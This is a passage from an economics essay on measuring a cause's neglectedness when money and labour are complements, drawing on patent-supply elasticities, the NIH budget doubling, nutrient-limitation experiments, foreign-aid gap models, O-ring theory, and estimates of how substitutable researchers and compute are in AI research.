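Both results can be right. Moretti and colleagues looked at one industry at a time, and an industry can recruit from other industries or from abroad. A whole country has fewer outside sources of workers. A small cause is more like an industry, and may be able to hire plenty of people at the going wage. But if some of them leave other valuable work, the world gains less than the cause does.

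How specialised the work is also matters. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, measured how readily researchers move between fields, using about eleven million US patent applications by seven million inventors from 1970 to 2019. They sorted the patents into 132 fields and used share-price reactions to patents to estimate the payoff to an inventor in each field. Because an influx of researchers can itself lower the payoff, they isolated changes in payoff that came from the value of the average patent and the size of the firms involved. When the payoff in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors in it rose by only 0.14%. The figure was 0.17% up to 1995 and 0.07% afterwards, perhaps because research has become more specialised.

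A supply elasticity like this can be turned into a value of p. Suppose a field pays all its workers the same wage w, and a 1% higher wage attracts e% more workers. To add one worker, the field has to pay that worker and also give everyone else a small rise. Differentiating the wage bill wN with respect to N gives the full cost:

cost of one more worker = w(1 + 1/e)

The normal wage in Field A is one unit, so p is 1 + 1/e. Hiring beats the prediction of 1/R if e is above 0.125, and beats adding more money if e is above 0.0125. The next table applies the estimates to Field A. It also includes a figure from a survey of how undergraduates expect to choose an occupation, which Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues quote for comparison.

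| Estimate | Supply elasticity | Cost of one more worker, in yearly wages | Return to a unit of money spent on hiring in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates choosing an occupation | 0.74 | 2.4 | 0.038 |
| Research fields, 1970–1995 | 0.17 | 6.9 | 0.013 |
| Research fields, 1970–2019 | 0.14 | 8.1 | 0.011 |
| Research fields, 1996–2019 | 0.07 | 15.3 | 0.006 |

In every row, a donor to A does much better by paying for workers than by adding to its other funds, which would return 0.0011. In the three rows for research fields, the return from paying for workers is within a factor of two of the 0.01 predicted from the total. This is partly luck, since A's mix is invented, but it shows how two errors can offset each other. Labour in A is worth far more than its wage, and it also costs far more than its wage to get.

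The costs in the table are probably too high. They are based on an elasticity with respect to patent values, and if inventors' pay rises by only 0.5% when patent values rise by 1%, the elasticity with respect to pay is twice as large. A funder may also be able to attract newcomers with fellowships or training places without raising everyone's pay. The elasticity also varies widely around the average. It was 2.27 for electronic circuitry, which implies that one more worker costs about 1.4 yearly wages, and 0.016 for the patent class called static stores, which implies more than 60.

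### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Few researchers had expected such a large and rapid increase, which makes it useful as a natural experiment.

Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, calculate that the budget grew by 76% after adjusting for consumer prices, but by 66% after adjusting for the prices of biomedical research inputs. The prices of those inputs therefore rose about 6% more than consumer prices, so most of the extra money bought more inputs rather than just raising the price of what laboratories were already buying.

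The funding most readily bought junior labour. The number of postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate) grew rapidly, while the number of principal investigators, the senior scientists who run laboratories, barely changed. Many of the new postdocs came from abroad, and about half of the foreign-born ones had trained outside the United States. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* cites an earlier finding that university funding for life sciences in this period led to roughly proportional growth in paid research posts for graduate students.

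Whether the money bought more science is less clear. The number of biomedical papers from US laboratories grew steadily after 1999, with no obvious jump. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study that compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one. It found that the grant had only a small effect on publications. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and that the quality of the papers may have improved.

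*Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compares biomedical postdocs before and after the increase, using national surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003 of people with doctorates. Postdocs stayed in their posts longer, but the number of papers each published did not change significantly. These averages combine groups that changed in different ways. US citizens stayed longer and published no more, while foreign permanent residents published more without staying significantly longer.

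Hur and colleagues also report that applications for NIH research grants rose by 43% and awards by 47%, so the success rate stayed at about 30%. The average grant grew by 23% after inflation.

This fits a field that could hire postdocs but could not quickly hire people to lead them. It would also fit other explanations, such as long delays between funding and results. A total in dollars would show neither the rise in postdocs nor the lack of new laboratory heads.

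### The short run and the long run

The supply of senior scientists did respond over a longer period. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* reports that the number of medical school faculty with PhDs grew by 48% between 1993 and 2004, a period that includes both the doubling and the growth of the biotechnology industry. A field that cannot hire another laboratory head this year may be able to train one within ten years.

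The estimates of Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also rise with time, though only modestly. Depending on the period, a 1% increase in payoff raises the number of inventors in a field by 0.05–0.18% within a year and by 0.12–0.3% over ten years. One more worker would cost about 4.3 yearly wages at the higher ten-year figure and about 9.3 at the lower. A biologist cannot become a computer scientist in a year, but a biology undergraduate can switch before starting a doctorate.

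Romer traces much of the delay to universities. A doctorate takes four to eight years, and science departments have little reason to expand when demand rises. Among white students at US universities, 12% of entrants planned to major in natural sciences, but only 8% of graduates had done so. For engineering, the figures were 9% and 5%. Immigration responded faster. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates awarded each year to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number awarded to non-citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000.

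The speed of spending also affects how much research the money buys. Freeman and Van Reenen argue that setting up five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as setting up one, so expanding gradually yields more research for the same money. NIH expanded rapidly instead. Its budget growth then fell to 3% in 2004 and had stopped by 2006, and by 2007 the budget's purchasing power for research was about 11% lower than in 2004. Young scientists who had trained during the boom then competed for scarce grants and posts.

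Funding cuts can also drive people out of a field faster than new funding can bring them in. *Before the Exodus?* reports a survey of 916 young biomedical scientists shortly after major changes to US science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than had felt that way six months earlier. These are only intentions, and some of those who expect to leave will stay. But if many do leave, the workforce will take years to recover even if the budget is restored, which is a reason to treat a field's current total with caution after a sharp cut.

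The right p for judging neglectedness therefore depends on when the work has to be done. A total may be fairly accurate for a problem that will need research for 30 years, because money spent on training can correct the mix of inputs. It is much less reliable if the important work has to happen within two or three years.

### Inputs without a market

A field cannot simply buy more of some inputs, such as experienced supervision, at any price. An organisation can hire a scientist with 15 years' experience away from another employer by offering a higher salary, but no salary can create another such scientist this year. Money can therefore solve one organisation's shortage but not the whole field's. Assessors who ask individual organisations whether they could fill a post with a larger budget may overestimate how easily the field can buy supervision.

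Trust is even harder to buy. Officials may listen to an adviser because the adviser's judgement has been sound for many years, and a newcomer with a larger budget has to earn the same trust. Offering to pay for it could make the officials more suspicious. Permission to work somewhere can also matter more than funding. One commenter on Kwa's post about tractability imagines an excellent plan to reduce air pollution in China that cannot use foreign money because the rules forbid it.

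The same commenter had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a possible area for donors but could not find any organisations working on it, so donors had nowhere to send money. Given enough time, they could pay people to found some. Estimating p means estimating how much money and time that would take.

An input can sometimes be valued even when it has no market. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, surveyed research-active professors at about 150 US institutions and asked how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would pay $68 to be free of one hour of administration, but only 10 cents for an extra dollar of research funding. The answers give a rough shadow price for an hour free of administration, which nobody sells.

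### Do fields spend their money well?

Even with steady prices, 1/R is exact only if the people in charge choose a good mix. Laboratories do respond to prices to some degree. Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff (2024), in *The Effect of Minimum Wage Changes on University Research Labs*, followed thousands of US laboratories through increases in state minimum wages, which make undergraduate assistants more expensive. The affected laboratories employed 7.1% fewer undergraduates than those whose labour costs had not changed, and seem to have given some of the work to graduate students. They also became 10% more likely to draw on supplementary funding, but only later, because grants fix a laboratory's budget in advance.

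Whole research systems seem to allocate inputs less well. Bertolotti and colleagues used their survey to estimate how productive each professor expected to be with more money or time, then calculated what would happen if these inputs went where they would add the most. Although more productive researchers already had more of both, reallocation could raise total output by about 160%, as much as a 40% increase in funding would under the present allocation. Bertolotti and colleagues regard these figures as plausible upper bounds because they rely on hypothetical choices and researchers' own beliefs about their productivity.

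Field A would gain about 178% from an even mix, so a loss on this scale is not absurd. But most of the waste in the survey could come from giving resources to the wrong people, whereas A has the wrong proportions of money and labour. Giving money to the wrong scientists lowers a field's output without necessarily making labour or money the scarcer input. This would show up as low tractability, and neither a single total nor separate totals for money and labour would reveal it.

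### How large is the error?

In Field A, 1/R is nine times too low for labour and nine times too high for money. The error for money grows quickly if the inputs are stronger complements. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 instead of 0.5, labour in A would return about ten times what 1/R predicts, close to its maximum, but money would return about 1/657 of the prediction. A donor could usually avoid so poor a return by paying for workers. The donation would then return slightly more than 1/R if a worker cost 8 units, and about an eighth of 1/R if a worker cost 80. The donor's worst case therefore depends more on how easily money can buy labour than on how strongly the two complement each other.

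The differences between causes can be far larger than a ninefold error. 80,000 Hours' scales cover eight orders of magnitude for importance, six for neglectedness and four for tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that the tractability scale is too wide.

Kwa defines tractability as the expected share of a problem that doubling its resources would solve, and takes 10% as a baseline. With logarithmic returns, a problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to be 10% solved. Kwa thinks most problems with any solution are easier than that. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but people rarely find such an opportunity in a problem that is also large and neglected. So the tractability of most problems worth considering falls between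 these limits, which differ by a factor of 100.

Kwa allows for exceptions. Clearing a pile of rubbish costs about the same per tonne from start to finish, so returns do not fall as the total grows. Other problems, such as teleportation, may be impossible or offer no way to begin. When one commenter asked whether the argument was circular, Kwa replied that its only assumption was that a problem's tractability does not change much with its neglectedness, and that the range followed from this. Another commenter suggested that people define problems to be mostly unsolved but still look manageable, which would make their tractabilities look similar. A third doubted that the lower limit holds for someone who has already tried every available method and failed.

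The argument also uses "doubling resources" to mean doubling all of them. In Field A, doubling both inputs raises value by 0.69. Doubling only the workers raises it by 0.60, and doubling only the money by 0.05. For a donor who cannot hire anyone, A is therefore about 14 times less tractable than Kwa's definition implies. On a logarithmic scale, that factor covers more than half of the hundredfold range.

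A single total is accurate enough to rank causes whose returns differ by factors of hundreds, but among causes within a factor of ten or so, the mix of inputs can decide the order. 80,000 Hours estimates that global health receives at least 3,000 times as much as factory farming. Suppose the mix made 1/R nine times too high for factory farming and nine times too low for global health. Factory farming would still be at least 37 times ahead, if the two were equal in importance and tractability. But tuberculosis research had only a twelvefold advantage over cancer research. A ninefold overestimate for tuberculosis would nearly remove that advantage, and a small underestimate for cancer would then reverse the ranking.

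In nuclear security, a drop in funding can look large or small depending on which total is used. Todd (2024), in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, points out that the MacArthur Foundation, the field's largest philanthropic funder, withdrew in 2020. Yearly philanthropic funding fell from $50 million to $30 million. Vasco Grilo replied that philanthropy had provided only about $47 million a year out of a total of roughly $4.04 billion, including government spending. Losing all philanthropic funding would reduce that total by only 1.16%.

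Todd agreed that a full account should include every source of funding, but added that only philanthropists can fund some kinds of work, such as lobbying. He called a single number for neglectedness "a useful approximation" and said finding good grants also requires breaking it down by type of resource. Grilo accepted this, but argued that nobody can say how much a fall in philanthropy matters without knowing how cost-effective philanthropy is compared with the other spending.

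If philanthropic spending falls by $20 million, 1/R rises by only about 0.5%. But if philanthropy is a separate input, its own neglectedness, one divided by the amount of philanthropic spending, rises by 67%. A philanthropic dollar does more good than the total implies if philanthropy's output elasticity is greater than its share of total spending, which is 1.16%, and less good if it is smaller. If 1% more philanthropic money would raise the field's output by 0.05%, a philanthropic dollar does about four times as much good as the total implies. If it would raise output by only 0.001%, the dollar does less than a tenth as much.

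Neither Todd nor Grilo had an estimate of that elasticity, but Todd's post contains a clue. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, had hired two grantmakers for nuclear security, one of them with long experience, expecting much more money than arrived. In 2023 they had only about $500,000 to give away. Todd suggested that smaller donors provide $3 million a year or more. The staff were already in place, so the missing input was money, which donors could supply directly.

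## Does the scarcest input alone set the return?

When inputs work only in fixed proportions, only the binding constraint, or bottleneck (the input whose shortage holds output down most), has any return, and adding more of anything else is wasted until someone fixes the shortage. People often state the objection in this strong form, but at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, other inputs also have some return. Longview's grantmakers were short of money, but that alone doesn't show that nothing else could have helped them.

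Ecologists and development economists have argued for decades about whether the scarcest input alone sets the return. Plants and national economies are imperfect models of a research field, since a field can hire people to fill a shortage, which plants cannot do, and governments change their behaviour when they receive aid. But ecologists can give four plots of the same meadow different inputs and compare the results, which donors can rarely do with a research field.

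### Liebig's law and the fertiliser experiments

The law of the minimum, named after the nineteenth-century chemist Justus von Liebig, holds that a plant's growth depends only on the nutrient in shortest supply relative to its needs. The usual illustration is a barrel with staves of unequal length. Water runs out over the shortest stave, so lengthening any other stave doesn't let the barrel hold more. Lengthening the shortest does, until another stave becomes the shortest.

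To test whether the scarcest input alone limits plant growth, experimenters leave one plot untreated, add nitrogen to a second, phosphorus to a third, and both to a fourth. If it does, one nutrient might help while the other does nothing, or neither might help because the plants are short of water. But nitrogen alone and phosphorus alone should never both raise growth in the same place.

Elser, Bracken and colleagues (2007) combined 653 freshwater, 243 marine and 173 land experiments in *Global analysis of nitrogen and phosphorus limitation of primary producers in freshwater*. On average, adding nitrogen or phosphorus alone raised growth in all three habitats, and adding both raised it much more. The two nutrients had equal effects on land and in fresh water, but nitrogen had the larger effect in the sea. Elser and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that adding one nutrient quickly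 leaves plants short of the other, which suggests that the two supplies are usually close to balanced.

These averages could arise even if only the scarcest nutrient limited growth at each site. If half of all lakes were short only of nitrogen and half only of phosphorus, each nutrient would raise average growth even though no lake responded to both. In *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*, Harpole, Ngai and colleagues (2011) therefore classified each of the 641 experiments that had all four treatments. They counted growth as higher if it exceeded the untreated plot's by at least 38.5%, the threshold that best matched a conventional statistical test.

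| What raised growth | Experiments | Share | Compatible with a strict minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only both nutrients together | 114 | 18% | Yes, if the supplies are nearly balanced |
| Either nutrient alone | 65 | 10% | No |
| One nutrient alone, and more growth once the other joined it | 141 | 22% | Yes |
| One nutrient, with no benefit from the other | 95 | 15% | Yes |
| Neither | 131 | 20% | Yes, if something else is short |
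| Some negative response | 95 | 15% | Mostly no |

Harpole and colleagues treat the first two rows, 28% of the experiments, as cases where both nutrients limit growth, and reject Liebig's law for at least one experiment in four. The first row is weaker evidence than this implies, because a pond that follows Liebig's law can land there. Suppose a pond has enough nitrogen for 100 units of growth and enough phosphorus for 120. Under the law, adding nitrogen raises growth by 20%, which is too little to count, and adding phosphorus does nothing. Adding plenty of both raises growth a lot, so the pond lands in the first row.

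Graded complementarity, where every input has some return but scarcer inputs have more, can produce the same result. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, doubling one of two balanced inputs raises output by a third, which is also below the threshold.

Lowering the threshold helps to separate the two explanations. The pond would move to the third row under a strict minimum, because only nitrogen would count as helping by itself, and to the second row under graded complementarity, because both nutrients would. When Harpole and colleagues lowered the threshold, the share of experiments in the second row rose sharply. This favours the graded version, although a lower threshold also counts more chance results as effects.

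The negative responses are a problem for both versions. In 59 experiments, adding one nutrient reduced growth and adding the other as well reversed the loss, perhaps because a lopsided supply upsets a plant's internal chemistry. The tenfold ceiling on how far 1/R can underestimate a return to labour in Field A depends on the assumption that no input ever reduces output. A very large grant to an organisation with nobody to manage the money might also reduce output.

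Other studies have found more limiting nutrients as researchers tested more of them. *Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation* (Browning and Moore, 2023) found that nitrogen limits growth in the subtropical gyres, iron limits it in most upwelling regions, and both often limit it in the waters between. Adding more kinds of nutrients generally increased growth. *Anaemic Streams* (Costello, Akinnifesi and colleagues, 2026) reports that iron and other trace metals frequently limit growth in streams. Some of the 131 experiments without a response may therefore have left out the limiting nutrient. But Harpole (2016) cites a global study in which about a quarter of sites showed no sign of nutrient limitation.

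The best evidence that a single input sets the limit comes from whole-lake experiments in Canada in the 1970s. *Toward an ecologically meaningful view* reports that cutting the phosphorus supply reduced growth in over-fertilised lakes, while cutting nitrogen or carbon did not.

The likely reason is that plankton can make up a nitrogen shortage by fixing nitrogen gas, an explanation that *Toward an ecologically meaningful view of resource stoichiometry in DOM-dominated aquatic systems* traces to the oceanographer Alfred Redfield. Plankton have no such source of phosphorus, so in the long run the bottleneck is the input that the system cannot make for itself. Similarly, a research field can train junior staff more easily than it can gain officials' trust.

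The bottleneck can also change over time. Harpole and colleagues describe a 17-year experiment on hay meadows in which nitrogen raised growth at first but later had no effect, possibly because the plants had run short of potassium. The amounts present also did not reliably show which nutrient was the bottleneck. In the 115 experiments with suitable data, the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus in the environment did not predict the type of response, possibly because the measured totals included nutrients in forms that plants cannot use. A funder who knows a field's money and headcount separately could be misled in the same way if much of the money is tied to particular projects.

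Liebig's law was about individual crop plants, but a meadow contains many species with different needs. A 2008 analysis by Danger and colleagues, which Harpole and colleagues cite, showed that a community can respond to several nutrients even if each species in it is limited only by the nutrient scarcest relative to its needs.

The same could happen in a research field of ten organisations that each need exactly one worker per unit of money. Suppose six have idle workers and four have idle money. An extra unit of money raises output if it goes to one of the six, and an extra worker raises output if they join one of the four. Both inputs therefore have a return in the field, although no organisation has more than one bottleneck. If workers and money could move freely between the organisations, the field would have a single bottleneck, or none if the idle workers and idle money matched.

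### The two-gap model of foreign aid

Development economists have used the strong form to decide how much money to give. Hollis Chenery and Alan Strout's 1966 model estimates how much aid a poor country needs to grow at a chosen rate. As *Foreign Assistance and Economic Development Revisited* (Fei and Ranis 1967) describes the model, a country at first lacks the skills to plan and carry out enough investment projects. Later it may lack savings to pay for investment, or foreign currency to pay for imports. The savings gap is the investment it needs minus what it saves, and the trade gap is the imports it needs minus what it exports. The aid required equals the larger gap.

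For example, a country with an income of $100 billion might want to grow by 5% a year. If each extra dollar of yearly output takes $3 of investment, it has to invest $15 billion. It can save $10 billion, so its savings gap is $5 billion. It also needs $20 billion of imports and exports only $12 billion, so its trade gap is $8 billion. Aid of $5 billion would cover the savings gap but leave the country unable to buy all the foreign machinery and materials it needs. In the model, the country therefore needs $8 billion of aid, and extra saving by its citizens would not reduce that amount.

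Once the $8 billion arrives, the two gaps become equal. Investment is still $15 billion, so domestic saving has to be $7 billion, and the other $3 billion the country could have saved goes unused. Fei and Ranis point out that this makes the theory very hard to test, because the national accounts balance in the same way whichever shortage came first. Chenery and Strout estimated the model's parameters for some fifty countries, but to do so they assumed the gaps were equal in the starting year, which removed the difference the theory was supposed to explain. An organisation's accounts are weak evidence for the same reason, since they record what it spent but not which shortage held it back.

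Even within the model, closing the larger gap does not reduce the return on aid to zero. Bacha (1982), in *Growth with Limited Supplies of Foreign Exchange*, derives how much the return falls. Let s be the share of income that a country saves, m the imported materials it needs per unit of output, and k the imported share of its investment goods. Aid raises growth by

(m + s) / (m + ks)

times as much while foreign currency is the bottleneck as it does afterwards. If s is 0.15, m is 0.1 and k is 0.4, the ratio is about 1.6, so closing the trade gap lowers the return by about 36%. Aid keeps a return because it adds to savings as well as to foreign currency. Bacha also describes a version in which idle factories gradually find export customers, so the two gaps merge over time.

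### Easterly's test

According to Easterly's *The Ghost of Financing Gap* (1999), academic economists had largely abandoned the model by the 1990s, but more than 90% of the World Bank's country economists still used some variant of it. The variant focused on investment. It implied that aid would raise investment at least dollar for dollar, and that investment would then raise growth in a fixed proportion within a few years.

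Easterly tested the first link, from aid to investment, in 88 countries with data from 1965 to 1995. Investment had a statistically significant relationship with aid and rose at least one for one with it in only six: Hong Kong, China, Tunisia, Morocco, Malta and Sri Lanka. Hong Kong and China received hardly any aid. In 53 countries, investment tended to be lower when aid was higher.

The second test compared growth with the previous year's investment in 138 countries between 1950 and 1992. In four of them (Israel, Liberia, Réunion and Tunisia), growth was proportional to investment, and each extra unit of output took two to five units of investment, the range economists usually assumed. Only Tunisia passed both tests, and with so many countries, one success could easily be luck.

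Defenders of the model often replied that investment was necessary for growth but not sufficient, which is close to what Liebig's law implies about a scarce nutrient. Easterly checked this against periods when economies grew by 7% a year or more. If a unit of growth takes 3.5 units of investment, 7% growth requires investing 24.5% of national income. Only 9% of the one-year periods and 11% of the four-year periods had that much investment. Even if a unit of growth takes just two units of investment, only 37% and 49% of the periods had enough.

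A one-year growth spurt might come from restarting idle factories, which takes no new investment even if capital is a strict bottleneck. The four-year results are harder to explain that way, so they count against a fixed need for capital. The aid results are less informative because a drought can both reduce investment and attract aid. Easterly limits the conclusions to the short run and notes that other research has found a robust long-run link between investment and growth.

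The failed predictions do not refute the law of the minimum in general. If a country's real bottleneck was skilled administrators, more capital would have achieved little. The mistake may have been to calculate the return on aid as if capital were the bottleneck everywhere. Filling gaps can also reward people for keeping them open. Easterly points out that a government has less reason to save if a larger shortfall brings more aid. A funder who promises to cover whatever a field lacks could create the same incentive.

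Ranaweera (2003), in *Foreign aid, conditionality, and ghost of the financing gap*, defends the lenders by arguing that they used such models flexibly, as a basis for discussion with donors and recipient governments. He adds that donors still need an estimate of how much aid a country requires. This is a reasonable defence of using the model to start a discussion, but not of the predictions that Easterly tested.

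### When the quality of every task multiplies

A weak input can do enormous damage even when other inputs also matter. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is named after the rubber seals in the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and the failure of this one type destroyed it.

In the model, a product requires n tasks. The quality of task i, written qᵢ, is the share of the product's potential value that is expected to survive that task. A quality of 0.95 could mean that the worker has a 5% chance of ruining the product, or that they always lower its value by 5%. Leaving out capital, and setting the value of a perfect product at 100, expected output is

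Y = 100 × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

In the O-ring model, as under a strict minimum, output is zero if any task has a quality of zero. Otherwise, the two give different results. The table compares them for a project with four tasks of quality 0.9 and one of quality 0.5. It also includes a CES function that gives the tasks equal weight and has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

| | Strict minimum | Elasticity of 0.5 | O-ring |
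|---|---|---|---|
| Output now | 50 | 77.6 | 32.8 |
| Gain from raising the weakest task to 0.6 | 10 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Gain from raising one strong task to 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Gain from raising all four strong tasks to 1 | 0 | 5.7 | 17.2 |

Under the O-ring model, the weakest task is the best one to improve, but the same improvement to a strong task does more than half as much good. Perfecting all four strong tasks raises output far more than slightly improving the weak one. Output is also lower than it would be if the weakest task alone determined it, because the small flaws in the strong tasks compound with the large one.

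A 1% improvement in any one of the five tasks raises output by 1%, whatever the quality of the others. This resembles the CES function with an elasticity of 1, except that improving all five tasks by 1% raises output by about 5%.

The model complicates the advice to go wherever skill is scarcest. If four colleagues all work at 0.9, raising the fifth worker from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 6.6 to output. If the colleagues all work at 0.5, the same improvement adds only 0.6. Firms with good staff will therefore pay most for another good worker, and Kremer shows that workers of similar skill end up in the same firms. A very able researcher might likewise do more good in a team that is already strong. This holds if value is proportional to output, but not if value is logarithmic in output.

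Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a task, so two mediocre chefs cannot substitute for one good chef. This is another reason a headcount can be a poor measure of labour.

The evidence for Kremer's model is indirect. Secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, which would follow if good secretaries work with good bankers, but employers might also pay them more out of fairness. Kremer accepts that each such fact could have other causes. Production can also involve complements at one stage and easy substitutes at another. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* combines complementary inputs in production with final goods that readily replace one another, and its model can generate fiftyfold differences in income between countries.

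### Strict and graded bottlenecks

The strict minimum is not an exact law even for nutrients, where the evidence is best because experimenters control the inputs. It still describes some single projects well over short periods, such as a bus without a driver. It is also a fair first guess about where to look, since of the 415 nutrient experiments that found some kind of limitation, only the 65 in which either nutrient worked alone clearly contradict it. But graded complementarity is the better default for comparing causes, because it can account for both those 65 experiments and most of the others, and it does not require a field of many organisations to have one bottleneck.

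How much this matters depends on how unevenly a field's resources are split between the two inputs. Each field below has 100 units in total, so 1/R gives a return of 0.01 to either input. Value is logarithmic in output, and the graded returns use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

| Money and labour | Labour, strict | Labour, graded | Money, strict | Money, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0011 |
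| 70 and 30 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.0043 |
| 55 and 45 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.0082 |

In Field A, both versions lead to nearly the same advice. In the last field, the strict version would lead a donor to give nothing, although a donation would do 82% as much good as the single total implies. It would also lead a worker to expect to do almost twice as much good as they could. For a field this close to balance, the single total is a better guide than the strict version.

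## How complementary are researchers and compute in AI research?

The elasticity of 0.5 used so far was only an example. Economists have tried to measure the actual elasticity between two important inputs to AI research, researchers and compute (computing power). They mostly want to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress without more chips, but the same number also determines how misleading it can be to add salaries and chip rentals into one total.

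### How to estimate an elasticity of substitution

Economists estimate the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute by observing what companies do when relative prices change. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily use compute in place of people will buy much more compute per employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep its mix the same. One year of a company's accounts isn't enough to estimate the elasticity, because a company that spends equally on staff and compute could have any elasticity.

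The equation follows from the CES function. If a company spends its money well, the ratio of the inputs' marginal returns equals the ratio of their prices. Let K be compute, H the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of a unit of compute. With equal weights, (K/H)^(1/σ) = w/r, or in logarithms

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r)

Unequal weights only add a constant, so the slope of a graph of ln(K/H) against ln(w/r) is the elasticity. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, compute per employee rises by 41% at an elasticity of 0.5, doubles at 1 and quadruples at 2. Spending on compute relative to spending on wages falls by 29%, stays the same or doubles, respectively. So an input that takes up more of the budget when it gets cheaper is a substitute for the other input.

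The method assumes that companies choose their mix sensibly, which is also what makes a single total exact.

### Opposite answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applied this method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. It used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

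They measured compute first as the raw amount of computation available for research, then as the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. They calculated that number by dividing the company's research compute by the compute it uses to train its main models. The second measure allows for the possibility that an idea has to work at close to full scale before anyone can rely on it.

| Data or method | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
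|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Using local wages to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity cannot be negative, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and compute are useful only in fixed proportions. So they are strong substitutes by the first measure and strong complements by the second. If Field A's 90 units are compute and its 10 units are labour, an extra unit of labour would add as much as 2.3 extra units of compute at an elasticity of 2.58. At an elasticity of zero, extra compute would add nothing.

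A hypothetical example shows how one company's history can give both answers. Over several years, the company's training runs and research compute each grow 1,000-fold, its staff grows tenfold, and compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages.

| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | 10 times lower | 100 times higher |
| Amount per employee | 100 times higher | 10 times lower |
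| Spending relative to wages | 10 times higher | 10 times higher |
| Implied elasticity | 2 | 0.5 |

Chips became cheaper, but frontier experiments grew faster than chip prices fell, so each experiment became far more expensive. The company spent more on compute as chip prices fell, which is what we would expect if compute could substitute for researchers. But if we measure the input in frontier experiments, the company spent more as the price rose, which is what we would expect if it could not do without them.

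Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The data for raw compute are better, but if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have left the estimate near 2.58. The estimate fell to −0.10, which counts against the raw measure, although the second model could also be wrong and still produce this drop.

The data on research compute are the weakest. A news report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. If the true ratio were different but constant, the slopes would stay the same, but a ratio that changed over time would change them a great deal. For example, if the invented company's research compute had grown only 100-fold, both measures would give an elasticity of 1. If it had grown 10,000-fold, they would give 3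 and 0.

The constant ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so the second estimate cannot show whether companies ran more or fewer of them. Algebraically, it depends only on how headcount responded to prices. For a given amount of training compute, a 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices went with a 0.1% rise in staff. The result would be much the same if companies were hiring as fast as they could at any price, whether or not people and experiments were complements.

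Later figures suggest a very different ratio. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. By these estimates, the three companies spent roughly three to nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs. Part of the gap may come from classification, since a large experimental run could count as either research or training.

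The estimate has other problems. The headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. More productive researchers might earn more and use more compute, which would look like a response to prices. In a forum exchange, Whitfill agreed that the cost of hiring very quickly would bias the estimate if that cost changed over time.

The raw-compute estimate is also less stable than its main figure suggests. Whitfill and Wu describe the alternative results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while the main estimate is above it. Allowing for errors in the data, two standard errors either side of the main estimates give a range of about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and anything up to about 0.7 for experiments. The range for experiments includes the 0.5 used in the earlier examples. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because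 the data cover only four companies.

### Will compute hold back AI that does research?

The elasticity matters most when a field cannot buy more of one input. This would happen in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms and so speed up further research, with a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines Epoch AI's objection that AI research depends on experiments that need compute, so a large influx of AI researchers would soon lack the compute to test their ideas.

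Epoch had no estimate for AI research, so it used an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7, the figure for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If the inputs start out balanced with equal weights, unlimited labour can raise output by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). In the post, this factor is the maximum speed of AI software progress relative to today's.

| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible speed-up |
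|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
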